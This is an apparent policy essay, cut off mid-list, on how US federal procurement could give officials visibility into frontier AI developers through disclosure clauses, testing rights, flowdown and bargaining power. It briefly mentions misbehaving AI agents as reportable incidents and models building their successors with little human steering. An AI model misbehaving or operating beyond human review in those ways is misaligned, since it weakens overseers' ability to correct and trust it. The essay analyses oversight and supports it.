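# Using federal procurement contracts to learn what frontier AI developers are doing

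## What the government wants to know, and how federal buying works

Federal procurement is how US government agencies buy goods and services from private suppliers. Those suppliers now include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A federal contract can require a supplier to disclose information, let the government test a product, meet security standards and report incidents. Some policy analysts have proposed that the government use such conditions to oversee frontier AI.

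Procurement is appealing mainly because the government has few other ways to see inside these companies. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) looks for a statute that would let a president make developers submit models for review before release. It rules out the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would probably reject the readings required. It considers the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's part in national defence, at more length because the Biden administration had used it as the basis for a federal reporting requirement that ended in January 2025. One part of the Act lets officials gather information from companies, but Ball and Frazier think it is meant for finding weak points in defence supply chains, and they doubt that it covers forcing a company to disclose a model. That doubt is strongest for the model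 itself, since facts about training runs or incidents are closer to the books and records that the Act already lets officials inspect. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum first published in 2024 by LawAI, a legal research institute, is more hopeful about the Defense Production Act and the emergency powers statute. It also lists conditions on federal funding among the promising tools, but says that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

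Congress had not passed a disclosure law for AI developers by the autumn of 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit duties on developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A week later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold 2026) described a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues 2026) points out that the state's law leaves open what those summaries must reveal about the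 models.

Meanwhile the government has become a customer. Federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### Seven things officials would want to know

Visibility into a frontier developer means reliable knowledge of seven things. Any contract term meant to provide visibility has to give the government reliable knowledge of at least one of them.

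1. New training runs and their scale. Advance notice gives officials time to ask for a risk assessment before the model exists, which is the sequence that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes.
2. Capabilities of unreleased models. Developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the agencies that must defend against its misuse, and defenders could use that interval to prepare.
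3. Results of the developer's own safety tests. A company decides whether to release a model partly on this evidence, and an official who has it can check the decision.
4. Use of models inside the company. A model that writes code and training data for its successor can cause harm before any customer has touched it.
5. Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so a foreign intelligence service that copies them gets the capability without paying to develop it.
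6. Incidents, including those away from government systems. A break-in or a misbehaving AI agent at one company is a warning to every agency that uses similar models.
7. Changes in the developer's safety rules. An agency that chose a supplier partly for its published commitments needs to know when the supplier weakens them.

Companies already publish some of this information on their own terms, which makes it hard to compare. Their internal use of AI models is the clearest example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what developers had disclosed about handing their own research over to AI agents. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used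 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. An official can't compare these figures, because the first is the share of work led by AI and the second is a ratio of agent to human labour. Pistillo and colleagues describe the disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own metrics.

Charnock and colleagues propose more useful questions: what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long models run without human steering, and how much of a company's internal computing goes to models that outsiders cannot use. They concede that the answers could expose research strategy to competitors or push rivals to automate faster, so they would have companies share the sensitive details confidentially with regulators or trusted third parties. A contract can provide a confidential channel for this.

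Developers' promises to tell the government about test results are weaker than they look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that developers publish, and gave one company's policy half marks for information-sharing because it used the words "may" and "aim to". The company said only that it aimed to inform the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it kept the freedom to revise its disclosure process.

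*The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. That is now the extreme case for the largest American developers, since they let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models, some of them unreleased. Officials are more likely to be unaware of a training run under way, or of a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

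Testing before release also misses security incidents. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from general release, as proof that serious security incidents happen whether or not a model is public. The group wanted incidents reported regardless of release, partly to catch near misses. In October 2026 it went further and proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

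### How a purchase runs

A purchase starts with a requirement, the agency's statement of what it needs. The agency then issues a solicitation, a document that invites offers and sets out the proposed terms. The solicitation also lists the evaluation factors, the criteria officials will use to compare offers. After comparing the offers and negotiating, the agency makes an award. The contract consists largely of clauses, which are standard paragraphs of obligations, some of them required by the purchasing rules. One official, the contracting officer, has the authority to sign, change and end the contract. Engineers and programme managers may want a disclosure term, but it isn't binding until a contracting officer puts it in the contract.

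Requirements left out of a contract are hard to add later. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Department of Defense first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. The officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables that no contract had specified, and began adding metrics to later awards. Likewise, an agency that wants information about a developer's training runs has to request it before signing the contract.

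Evaluation factors are a less forceful way to ask for information. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) distinguishes a floor, a pass-or-fail condition that a vendor must meet to be eligible, from a discriminator, which earns a vendor a better rating. An agency could give credit to companies that submit their models for government testing without requiring it. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, thinks the discriminator often has more effect at first, since it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate, and that it can later become a floor. The agency needs someone able to judge the answers. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) officials told GAO that they had struggled to write effective evaluation factors for one AI purchase because they lacked technical experts.

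After the award, the contracting officer can modify the contract within limits. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts disaster-planning documents, because a new award would have missed their deadlines. The existing terms restricted what they could add, and they could not require the vendor to do the post-award testing they wanted. As a last step, the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, or for cause when the supplier fails to perform.

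### Four ways to get a frontier model

Agencies usually buy through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which they supplement with their own rules. An agency with unusual needs can negotiate a custom contract with a single vendor, as VA did for software that screened veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. This gives the agency the most room to set its own terms, but VA leaders told GAO that such awards can take two years. Agencies can buy commercial products faster, and 2025 executive orders direct them to buy such products wherever practicable. A frontier model on general sale will often count as a commercial product.

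The second route, an order from a schedule, also appeals because it is fast. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the rest of the government, keeps these catalogues of pre-approved vendors and negotiated prices, and other agencies order under contracts GSA has already signed. In August 2025 GSA reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use. The ordering agency inherits most of the terms, so GSA's drafting matters more than the skill of any one buyer.

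Some agencies can also sign an other transaction agreement, a legal form for research and prototype deals that is exempt from most of the FAR. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War under a September 2025 executive order) used this form for its July 2025 awards to four leading AI companies. It suits firms that worry about their intellectual property or don't want to build government-specific accounting systems. GAO has found that it also risks less accountability and transparency than a FAR contract. The parties can agree to almost any disclosure terms, but if they include none, no standard clause applies by default.

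Finally, an agency can get a model through a company other than its developer. Cloud companies sell access to other firms' models, and integrators, the contractors that assemble systems for agencies, build models into their products. GSA acquired a chatbot when it bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor offered the chatbot as an extra that nobody had specified.

In that last case, the developer may never deal with the government. The company that signs with the agency is the prime contractor. A subcontractor supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor, and owes its duties to that company. Government terms reach the subcontractor through a flowdown, a requirement that the contractor pass an obligation on. Tillipman notes that prime contractors have reason to pass obligations on even when not required to, because a supplier's failure can make their own certifications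 to the government false and expose them to liability. These obligations might include incident reporting and cooperation with audits. It is less certain how far a cloud company could press such terms on a frontier developer whose models its customers want.

### Who writes the terms, and whom they protect

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for the whole government. Its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor, and encourages them to test products before award. Each agency must then write its own policy to carry out the memorandum. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the shared contracts and drafts clauses for them, while the Pentagon buys for defence.

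CAISI tests models under agreements with developers but buys nothing. The agreements at first covered OpenAI and Anthropic, and since May 2026 have also covered Google, Microsoft and xAI. Tillipman reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by that month. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the agreements and guidance predate the change and use the older acronym. Contracting officers could demand answers from developers, but most cannot assess a frontier model themselves, and the people best able to interpret the answers work at CAISI, which has no contract. A March 2026 memorandum of understanding, under which CAISI supports evaluations for GSA's shared AI platform, slightly narrows this gap between expertise and contracting authority.

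These offices write two kinds of contract terms. Developer-facing terms give the government information about the company that makes the model, such as what it is training or what went wrong in its laboratories. Buyer-protecting terms protect the government's data or its freedom to use what it has paid for. A rough test is whether the information would interest an official who had bought nothing, as news of a dangerous unreleased model would, but a promise to delete an agency's files when the contract ends would not.

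Many of the clauses written in 2025 and 2026 fail that test, usually by design. An early draft of GSA's AI clause claimed a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", a term about the buyer's freedom that GSA had dropped by June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version took effect on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation, an approved departure from the purchasing rules that agencies can use before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause's aim as safeguarding government data in systems built on large language models. Contractors must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, a much narrower trigger than a security incident at the developer.

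Two provisions do concern the developer, at least in part. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor has seven calendar days to disclose a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias in its outputs or degrades its performance. The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness and other factors it chooses. Both provisions cover the product the agency is using. An official would learn that the product's guardrails had weakened, but might not learn that the company had rewritten its safety policy or was using a stronger model internally. The clause generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses internally and does not deliver to the government, so it largely leaves out one of the seven items.

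The clause's flowdown to subcontractors further limits what the government can learn. During the comment period, an Nvidia executive argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final text extends the requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is a sensible way to protect data, but a developer may have no obligations to the government under the clause if its model runs entirely on a cloud company's servers and it never handles an agency's files.

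## How much bargaining power federal spending gives

A frontier developer will accept disclosure terms broader than GSA's only if it would lose something by refusing. Direct spending is the obvious measure of that loss, and the best-known federal spending on frontier AI is under four agreements that the Pentagon signed in the summer of 2025.

### The 2025 Pentagon awards

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025, and the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each. According to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), all four are fixed-amount other transaction agreements for prototypes. Their stated purposes are nearly the same, to develop prototype frontier AI for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains".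 Enterprise here means the Pentagon's administrative work, and OpenAI (2025) gave health care for service members and the analysis of purchasing data as examples. The July notice lists a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI. The Pentagon's AI office named xAI the same day in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), so AIQ Phase is presumably the entity through which xAI signed.

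The Pentagon committed far less than the $200 million ceiling on each agreement. At signing, it obligated (legally set aside) $1,999,998 for each company, 1% of the maximum. The rest depends on options that the Pentagon may never exercise, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The notices estimated completion by July 2026, but Anthropic described a two-year agreement, and later records run to mid-2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, shows that the OpenAI agreement had been extended by a year but still had only $2.0 million obligated as of March 31, 2026. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows the same sum for Anthropic as of August 2025. Money for later work on classified networks may have gone through other agreements. US Cyber Command alone committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in October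 2025 for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, which is more than the Pentagon's AI office had obligated under its $200 million agreement with the company.

Little is public about the disclosure, testing and security terms of these agreements, and the AI office's announcement gives none. Most of what is known comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision under which the Pentagon and the company exchange information. The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their own future products might pose. The stated purpose, according to the AI Now Institute's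 extract from the article, is to understand the risks of "near-term frontier AI models" and avoid strategic surprise.

That provision covers one of the seven information items, the capabilities of unreleased models, and no other known term in these agreements gives officials more visibility into what developers are doing. But a forecast is a company's opinion of its own model. The published wording does not require a developer to hand over test results or let officials test a model before release, though the redacted parts may contain stronger terms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called such self-reporting a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessment. Her objection is a good reason to check the forecasts, but officials are still better off having them.

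Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have acknowledged more plainly that they work with the four companies to understand how those companies test their models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. These evaluations test the model as delivered. The known security conditions came from separate clearance and cloud-authorisation processes that applied before the July 2025 award.

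### The awards against company revenue

OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards each have a $200 million ceiling over two years, which comes to $200 million a year for the two companies together. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026, so the awards bring in at most about 0.2% of their revenue. The money obligated at signing comes to about $2 million a year for the pair, or 0.002%.

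The Pentagon awards have become a smaller share of the developers' revenue as the companies have grown. Breaking Defense put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $10 billion in June 2025, so its Pentagon award, with a ceiling of $100 million a year, would have supplied at most 1% of that. All four awards' ceilings together come to $400 million a year, about 0.04% of a Pentagon budget of roughly a trillion dollars, so the Pentagon could afford to become a more important customer. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports that federal AI contracting is growing significantly. But the government would have to pay OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $10 billion a year, fifty times their two ceilings, to supply a tenth of their mid-2026 revenue.

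The four awards leave out a good deal of federal business, including sales to civilian agencies and through other companies. But some of the civilian sales bring in almost no revenue.

### What a one-dollar sale does to the buyer's power

In 2025 GSA began negotiating single government-wide prices with technology companies under a programme called OneGov. On August 12 it announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Nine days later it announced a Google package at "deeply discounted prices" (GSA, 2025), which cost $0.47 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. In September xAI offered its Grok models at $0.42 per organisation, which GSA (2025) described as the lowest price and longest duration to date.

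Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* quotes an interview in which Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of the programme, said that it used "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point". GSA used that leverage to get a low price, which weakened the government's bargaining power on everything else. A buyer normally enforces a contract by withholding payment, demanding a reduction or declining to renew. At a price of one dollar, withholding or reducing payment is worthless as a remedy, and declining to renew costs the company no revenue.

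A company that sells to the government for a dollar still wants something from the sale, perhaps federal staff who are used to its product, a customer it can mention to others, or a renewal at full price. The offer is therefore evidence that the company values its place in government at far more than a dollar. GSA took that value as a discount, but it could have taken part of it as information, for instance by paying an ordinary price in return for a copy of the safety-test report on each new model.

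The best time for an agency to trade its business for information such as test reports is before its first order. Once employees have built the tool into their work, dropping it takes the agency time and money, while the company loses only the one-dollar promotional price. When that price ends, the agency must also negotiate a new one, and it may give up its request for test reports first.

### Sources of power besides spending

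Large corporate clients often treat a sale to the government as evidence that a product is secure and reliable, according to a news story, republished by LexisNexis, about OpenAI's plans to sell to the government through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The story gives no sales figures, but OpenAI and xAI evidently thought their government work was worth advertising, because both used their Pentagon awards to launch "for Government" businesses. The effect is easier to see when the government rejects a supplier. After the government moved to exclude Anthropic in early 2026, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt".

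The government completely controls the market for classified work. Anthropic accepted 18 months of vetting by the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency to get a top-secret facility clearance. An agency could ask for more information during such vetting, particularly about the security of model weights, since the process already examines whether a company can protect secrets. A developer that cares little about defence customers could stay out of this market.

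Flowdown reaches developers that sell to the government indirectly. The Pentagon has used Claude through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, and defence contractors build Claude into their own products. Suppose an agency's contract requires a cloud company to report incidents and to pass that duty on to the developer. The cloud company must get the developer's agreement or break its own contract, and the developer must agree or lose that sales channel. If several agencies do this, the developer gets the same demand from several of its largest distributors.

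This pressure has limits. A cloud company can drop the developer's model from its government catalogue and keep selling it to everyone else, so the developer loses only the federal share. Developers also have more channels than they used to. OpenAI, for example, changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds. A developer with several distributors can avoid the one with the strictest terms, so flowdown works best when every agency uses the same clause. Google and Microsoft also build their own AI models, and a rival developer would be reluctant to send them its test results. An agency can solve that problem by having the developer report directly to the government. The narrow flowdown in GSA's 2026 clause leaves most of this pressure unused.

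Exclusion can cost a company far more than its contracts are worth. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement of the government's measures against it would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If "multiple" means at least two, the loss would be at least $2 billion, which is ten times the $200 million ceiling and about a thousand times the $2 million the Pentagon had obligated. Most of the loss would be in business with other companies. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

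Anthropic made this estimate in a lawsuit, where it had reason to put the figure high. Nobody observed the full loss, because an injunction in March 2026 limited the immediate effects. The estimate also includes losses from measures the government could not lawfully take. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor but had no authority to make its contractors stop all business with Anthropic. A threat that stays within that ruling would put less pressure on a developer.

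### What the supplier can withhold

The government and its contractors can threaten each other. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel all the government contracts held by Elon Musk's companies. Fortune (2025) valued those contracts at more than $38 billion over the years. Musk responded by suggesting he would retire the Dragon capsule, NASA's main way of getting astronauts to the International Space Station. The following month the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, another Musk company.

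Agencies also come to depend on particular AI models. Until February 2026, Anthropic was the only company to have supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. That February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors to choose from. He was right in one sense, since OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network the same day the government broke with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

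Moving the work took much longer than signing the replacement agreement. The president's order allowed a six-month phase-out. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the Pentagon had fast-tracked the migration and expected to finish the classified part by October, about seven months after the break. An agency with less money or urgency would presumably take longer. Meanwhile, the government remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April 2026 White House officials discussed possible collaboration on the company's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

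The Pentagon has since tried to reduce its dependence. In May 2026 it signed agreements for classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. The aim was partly to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. The Pentagon now has more alternatives, but fewer than seven, because Nvidia is mainly a chip company and Amazon Web Services mainly a cloud company, and neither is an obvious replacement for the developer of the best available model.

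A supplier with few rivals can also refuse a term outright, and OpenAI may have done so. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that an updated version of OpenAI's agreement sought "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should turn down as few Pentagon requests as possible. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. On either account, the Pentagon was using its bargaining power to control what the model would do, and a buyer that presses hard for such control has less to offer in return for disclosure.

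### When a term will hold

A disclosure term works when complying costs the company less than losing all its federal-linked business, and when the agency can do without the supplier. Federal-linked business includes direct sales, sales through cloud companies and contractors, and sales to private customers who would leave if the government did. The second condition matters because a company gives less weight to a threat it doubts the agency will carry out. If the company would lose L dollars a year and estimates the chance of that loss at p, it has reason to comply as long as the yearly cost of complying, C, is less than p × L.

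L could be $100 million a year for a narrow threat, the full yearly value of one Pentagon ceiling, or $2 billion for a broad threat, the low end of Anthropic's estimate. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agency would really leave, it expects to lose $10 million a year under the narrow threat and $200 million under the broad one.

Sharing existing safety-test reports would cost a company little, because it has already written them for its own release decisions. It would pay mainly for staff time to remove sensitive details, and it would take some risk of a leak. If that comes to $1 million a year, the company would readily comply under either threat. Under the narrow one, it would comply even if it saw only a 2% chance of losing the business. It would not comply, though, if it expected no more than the money the Pentagon had obligated at signing, which is about $1 million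 a year for each company, so even this inexpensive term depends on the prospect of larger purchases later.

Giving the government access to unreleased models costs the company much more, because it has to provide secure access and engineers, and testing may delay a release. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $960 million a week. If a week's delay costs it 5% of that, or $48 million, four such delays a year cost about $190 million. The expected loss under the narrow threat is far smaller, and even a certain loss of $100 million would be cheaper than complying. Under the broad threat, complying is only slightly cheaper than refusing, and refusing becomes cheaper if the company puts the chance of the loss at 5%.

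A testing requirement need not be that heavy a burden, since the developers that let CAISI test their models already do so voluntarily. Companies might accept a contract term that copied the voluntary arrangement, and its main benefit would be to make it harder for them to withdraw. A term that let the agency set the timing of tests or delay a release would be a much heavier burden.

The agency's dependence on the developer is the harder problem. Officials most want early access to the most capable unreleased model, and its developer is the supplier they would find hardest to replace. The clearest sign of this is the interest in Mythos while Anthropic was excluded. Any developer in the same position could reasonably put p close to zero. Before asking for such access, an agency should have a second supplier's model running on the same work.

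## Legal routes for putting a condition into a purchase

An agency with enough bargaining power to get a disclosure term still needs legal authority to write one. Frontier-model testing is voluntary under the executive order of June 2, 2026, and Tillipman describes three ways the government could make it a condition of its purchases. Congress can pass a statute about what agencies buy, the president's officials can turn a policy into purchasing rules and contract clauses, or an agency can write a preference into a single solicitation. The less formal routes work faster and are less visible to the public.

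### A statute about what agencies buy

Passing a statute is slow, but bills are public and companies can argue over them in committee. Once a statute is in force, companies can challenge it mainly on constitutional grounds, and a new president cannot cancel it. A statute also removes the biggest obstacle to unusual terms, the FAR's general bar on adding terms that depart from customary commercial practice when agencies buy commercial products. The bar does not apply if a statute requires the term or the agency approves a waiver, as Tillipman explains in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026).

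Tillipman uses an accessibility law as a template. Under *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended*, federal agencies must make sure that the electronic technology they develop, buy, maintain or use is accessible to people with disabilities, unless this would impose an undue burden on the agency. The law places no duty on software companies, but an agency can't ordinarily buy an inaccessible product, so a company that wants federal business has to show that its product meets the standard. Industry and government together drew up a form for doing so, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. According to Tillipman, other public bodies and large companies then began asking vendors for the same proof, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain a separate federal version. As a result, private customers also got more accessible software.

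Those vendors faced pressure from purchasing and also from the Justice Department, which enforced disability law against digital services. Hill (2022) told a Senate committee that regulation was essential, but that the government, through its $650 billion in annual purchases, could also change suppliers' behaviour as virtually no other buyer could.

A disclosure statute for frontier AI would have weaker commercial incentives behind it than the accessibility requirement does. Federal sales are a much smaller share of revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic than for a typical government software supplier. Private customers also get accessibility features once a vendor has built them, but they gain nothing from a confidential report to the government about a training run. The closest equivalent to the accessibility template would be a standard summary of government test results, which a bank or a hospital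 could also request.

Section 508 also shows how slowly a statutory standard can change. European officials drew on two proposed American revisions when they wrote their own accessibility standard for public purchasing, and they finished first. Microsoft's *It’s time to update the U.S. public accessibility procurement standard* urged the US Access Board to copy the European text. The board published its revision in January 2017, about sixteen years after the original standards. As *The Section 508 Update* explains, the revision aligned the American rules with the European ones to create a larger market, and federal buyers then had up to six months to add the new rules to their purchasing policies. Frontier models change far too fast for such a process, so a disclosure statute would do better to set the duty to report and let CAISI revise the list of tests.

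### Executive policy turned into rules and clauses

The president can start the second route alone, with an executive order. OMB then tells agencies in a memorandum how to carry out the order, and agencies or the council that writes the FAR turn the memorandum into contract language. They can amend the regulations, which takes longest, or use a class deviation. In late 2025 the Commerce Department (2025) used a deviation to require its contracting officers to follow rewritten FAR text on commercial purchases and leave a standard clause and a standard provision out of new contracts. An agency can add a disclosure clause by deviation just as easily.

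OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, is the main example for AI purchases. OMB issued it on April 3, following an executive order of January 23, 2025. It also rests on the Advancing American AI Act, in which Congress told OMB to find a way to keep AI contracts in line with federal guidance.

The OMB memo applies to contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025. It also applies when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract after that day. GSA made its one-dollar deal for Claude a few weeks earlier, so the memo would probably apply to it only if the deal is extended. Agencies had until the end of December 2025 to revise their purchasing procedures.

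The memo covers AI systems and services that agencies buy, or that others buy on their behalf. OMB left out common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. It also left out AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. A chatbot subscription is covered because AI is its main purpose.

OMB also excluded the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as a component of a national security system. The legal definition of such systems covers intelligence work, command of military forces, weapons and classified networks, but not routine administration. The Pentagon therefore has to follow the memo when it buys a chatbot for payroll staff, but not when it buys a model for a classified network. The memo doesn't cover most frontier models used in military and intelligence work, where officials have the most reason to want information about the developer.

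Most of the terms OMB asks for protect the buyer. The table marks those that would also give an official information about the developer.

| Subject | What OMB requires or suggests | What it reveals about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public inputs and outputs without its explicit consent | Nothing |
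| Lock-in | Contracts must reduce the cost of switching, for example through portable data and models, knowledge transfer and transparent pricing | Almost nothing beyond licensing and prices |
| Testing before award | Agencies must test proposed products as far as practicable | Capabilities of the product on offer, not of unreleased models |
| Monitoring after award | Agencies must be able to evaluate the system regularly, using test data that the vendor cannot see | How the delivered product performs |
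| The vendor's own testing | Contracts must detail the vendor's testing and validation procedures, and must let the agency share the methods and results internally | Part of the developer's own test evidence |
| New features | Agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features | Changes to the product |
| Model documentation | Agencies may favour vendors that document decisions about developing the underlying model | Some facts about how the developer built the model |

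The requirement on the vendor's own testing comes closest to giving the government visibility into what developers are doing. An agency has to write the vendor's testing procedures into the contract, and if it lets the vendor run the evaluation, it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. A contracting officer could use that wording to ask for the safety tests a developer ran on the model it is selling. But OMB protects only the agency's right to share the results internally. An agency that wants to share them with CAISI should write that permission into the contract.

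The suggestion about model documentation appears in a footnote, among several practices that make it easier to change vendors. An agency could still use it, without new policy, to ask how a developer trained and tested a model.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a companion memo of the same date, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an impact assessment that includes a summary of the data behind the system. An agency that cannot get access to the model may instead query the service, or send the vendor test data and collect the results, so a vendor can satisfy the memo without opening its model.

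The agency decides whether a use is high-impact, and it can get this wrong. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that the department had failed to label its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact because leaders had equated it with a search engine. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the mislabelling let VA avoid OMB's oversight requirements, intentionally or not. Agencies have also been slow to share what they learn from AI purchases. OMB wanted them to add model contract clauses to a common online repository, but officials at four agencies, including GSA, told GAO that they weren't prepared to contribute because their policies didn't require them to collect such lessons.

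Companies can resist executive policy by lobbying, as they did while GSA was drafting its AI clause, or by suing, as some contractors have over a 2025 requirement to certify that they do not run unlawful diversity programmes. Outsiders who want stricter terms have less recourse. Executive orders usually state that they create no right anyone can enforce in court, and the order of June 2 does too.

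Executive policy is also easy to reverse. M-25-22 replaced a memo that the previous administration had issued the year before. President Trump had already revoked President Biden's main AI order, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that this didn't undo what agencies had done under it, so OMB had to rewrite the guidance itself. Both 2025 memos were still on OMB's list of memoranda in July 2026.

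### A preference in one solicitation

Without any new rule, an agency can favor suppliers that cooperate with government testing by making cooperation an evaluation factor in its next solicitation. A contracting officer can also consider cooperation when deciding whether a company is responsible, meaning capable and reliable enough to receive a contract. A prime contractor can ask its own suppliers to cooperate. These steps can take weeks, while a memo or a statute takes months or years.

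An agency can make the factor a pass-or-fail floor only when enough good suppliers already meet it. Otherwise it risks receiving one offer or none. It also has to defend the exclusion if a losing company objects. A discriminator, or scoring advantage, needs only one company willing to cooperate. Its rivals may then start cooperating before anyone requires it, because the extra credit could decide a close competition. Once most of them cooperate, the agency can set a floor with little risk. The government's security programme for cloud services went from guidance to a practical requirement and finally into statute.

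An evaluation factor that rewards only participation would do little in frontier AI, because the companies that already have testing agreements with CAISI would all earn the same credit. A useful factor has to reward something that some of them don't yet do.

Suppose an agency is buying a chatbot for its staff and scores offers out of 100, with 60 points for technical quality, 30 for price and 10 for government testing. (Many agencies use ratings such as "good" and "outstanding" instead of points, but the logic is the same.) The solicitation could award the testing points as follows:

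- 4 points if the developer let CAISI test the offered model before its public release;
- 3 points if the developer promises the same for every later model it supplies under the contract;
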